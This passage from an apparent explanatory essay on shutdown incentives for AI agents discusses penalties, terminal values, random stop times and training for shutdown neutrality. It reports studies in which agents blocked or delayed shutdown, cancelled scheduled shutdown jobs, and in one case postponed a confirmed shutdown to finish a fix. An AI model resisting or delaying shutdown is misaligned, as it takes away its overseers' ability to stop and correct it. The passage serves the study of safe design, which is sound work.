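The last ten steps in the deterrence example are dangerous only because the penalty can be applied only while the agent is running. In training, a designer can audit the finished run and deduct the 5 points before assigning the final score. If the audit catches misconduct with probability $d$, the expected penalty is $5d$ at every step, including the last, which deters the agent whenever $d$ is above 0.2.

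After training, there may be no score left to reduce as a penalty. Thornley suggests that people could pledge to work against the interests of agents that resist shutdown, for example by refusing to trade with them. This threat can deter an agent that cares about what happens after shutdown, but if people carry it out only then, it would not deter an agent that values only earlier reward. Oversight without a stated penalty may not be enough either. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, telling agents that someone would review their actions did not significantly reduce how often they blocked the outcome.

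### Judging the state left behind

When the shutdown time is fixed, placing a terminal value on the state the agent leaves behind can prevent much of the damage from reckless last actions. This is riskier when the agent can influence the shutdown time, because an agent that expects to leave a better result by working longer has a reason to delay. In one of Biyani and colleagues' trials, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but still postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. Giving credit for unfinished work that a person or a replacement can continue would reduce this incentive.

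A designer could set the terminal value exactly equal to what the agent would gain by continuing. Cullen and colleagues trace a correction of this kind to a 2015 proposal by Armstrong. This removes the agent's incentive to delay or hasten shutdown, but only if the estimate is right. A slight underestimate gives the agent an incentive to continue, and a slight overestimate gives it an incentive to stop.

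The value also has to count only once, at the actual stop. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show what can go wrong when an agent learns its rewards from people's choices between short, cut-off runs. In their model, people judge each run by its rewards plus the value of the state it ends in. A common learning method assumes that people judge only the rewards, so it treats being in a valuable state as a reward in itself.

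In their example, the agent loses 1 point per step in a halfway state that leads to a prize of 20 points. After the prize, it usually spends a very long time in a state that gives no reward. If the learned reward gives the halfway state even 1 point per step, the agent's best policy under that reward is to stay there forever. It then never takes the prize and actually loses a point at every step, which is the worst possible result.

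### Hiding the moment or removing the choice

A random stop can deter misconduct if δ is high enough, but it doesn't keep the agent from trying to influence the shutdown. In Saklakov's model, a patient agent that faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step should resist immediately if the cost of resisting is below the threshold, whereas an agent with a distant known stop can have reason not to interfere for most of the run.

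A more direct way to deal with this is to make a stop that the agent can influence more like a fixed one. When Zhang and colleagues asked agents to carry out the decision themselves, the agents blocked the outcome in 82% of self-preservation cases. When the step was already scheduled and would go ahead unless they interfered, they blocked it in fewer than half. They objected slightly more often, but objecting did not stop the step. Sometimes they cancelled the scheduled job, so the operator needs a way to detect and undo such interference.

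### Good conduct that doesn't depend on the future

The remaining option is to train the agent so that it would behave well even if nothing could happen to it later. Thornley considers two forms of this the first lines of defence: training an agent to always do what people want, and training one to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both depend on complicated human preferences. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting, but avoiding it by satisfying the user doesn't. Neutrality is meant to be easier to train because the length of a run is simple to measure, but it doesn't improve an agent's other goals, so a neutral paperclip maker still does whatever makes the most paperclips while it is running.

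As with cooperation in repeated games, the best test of such training is how the agent behaves in the last few steps before a shutdown it knows is coming, when it has a real chance to delay the shutdown or gain by misbehaving.
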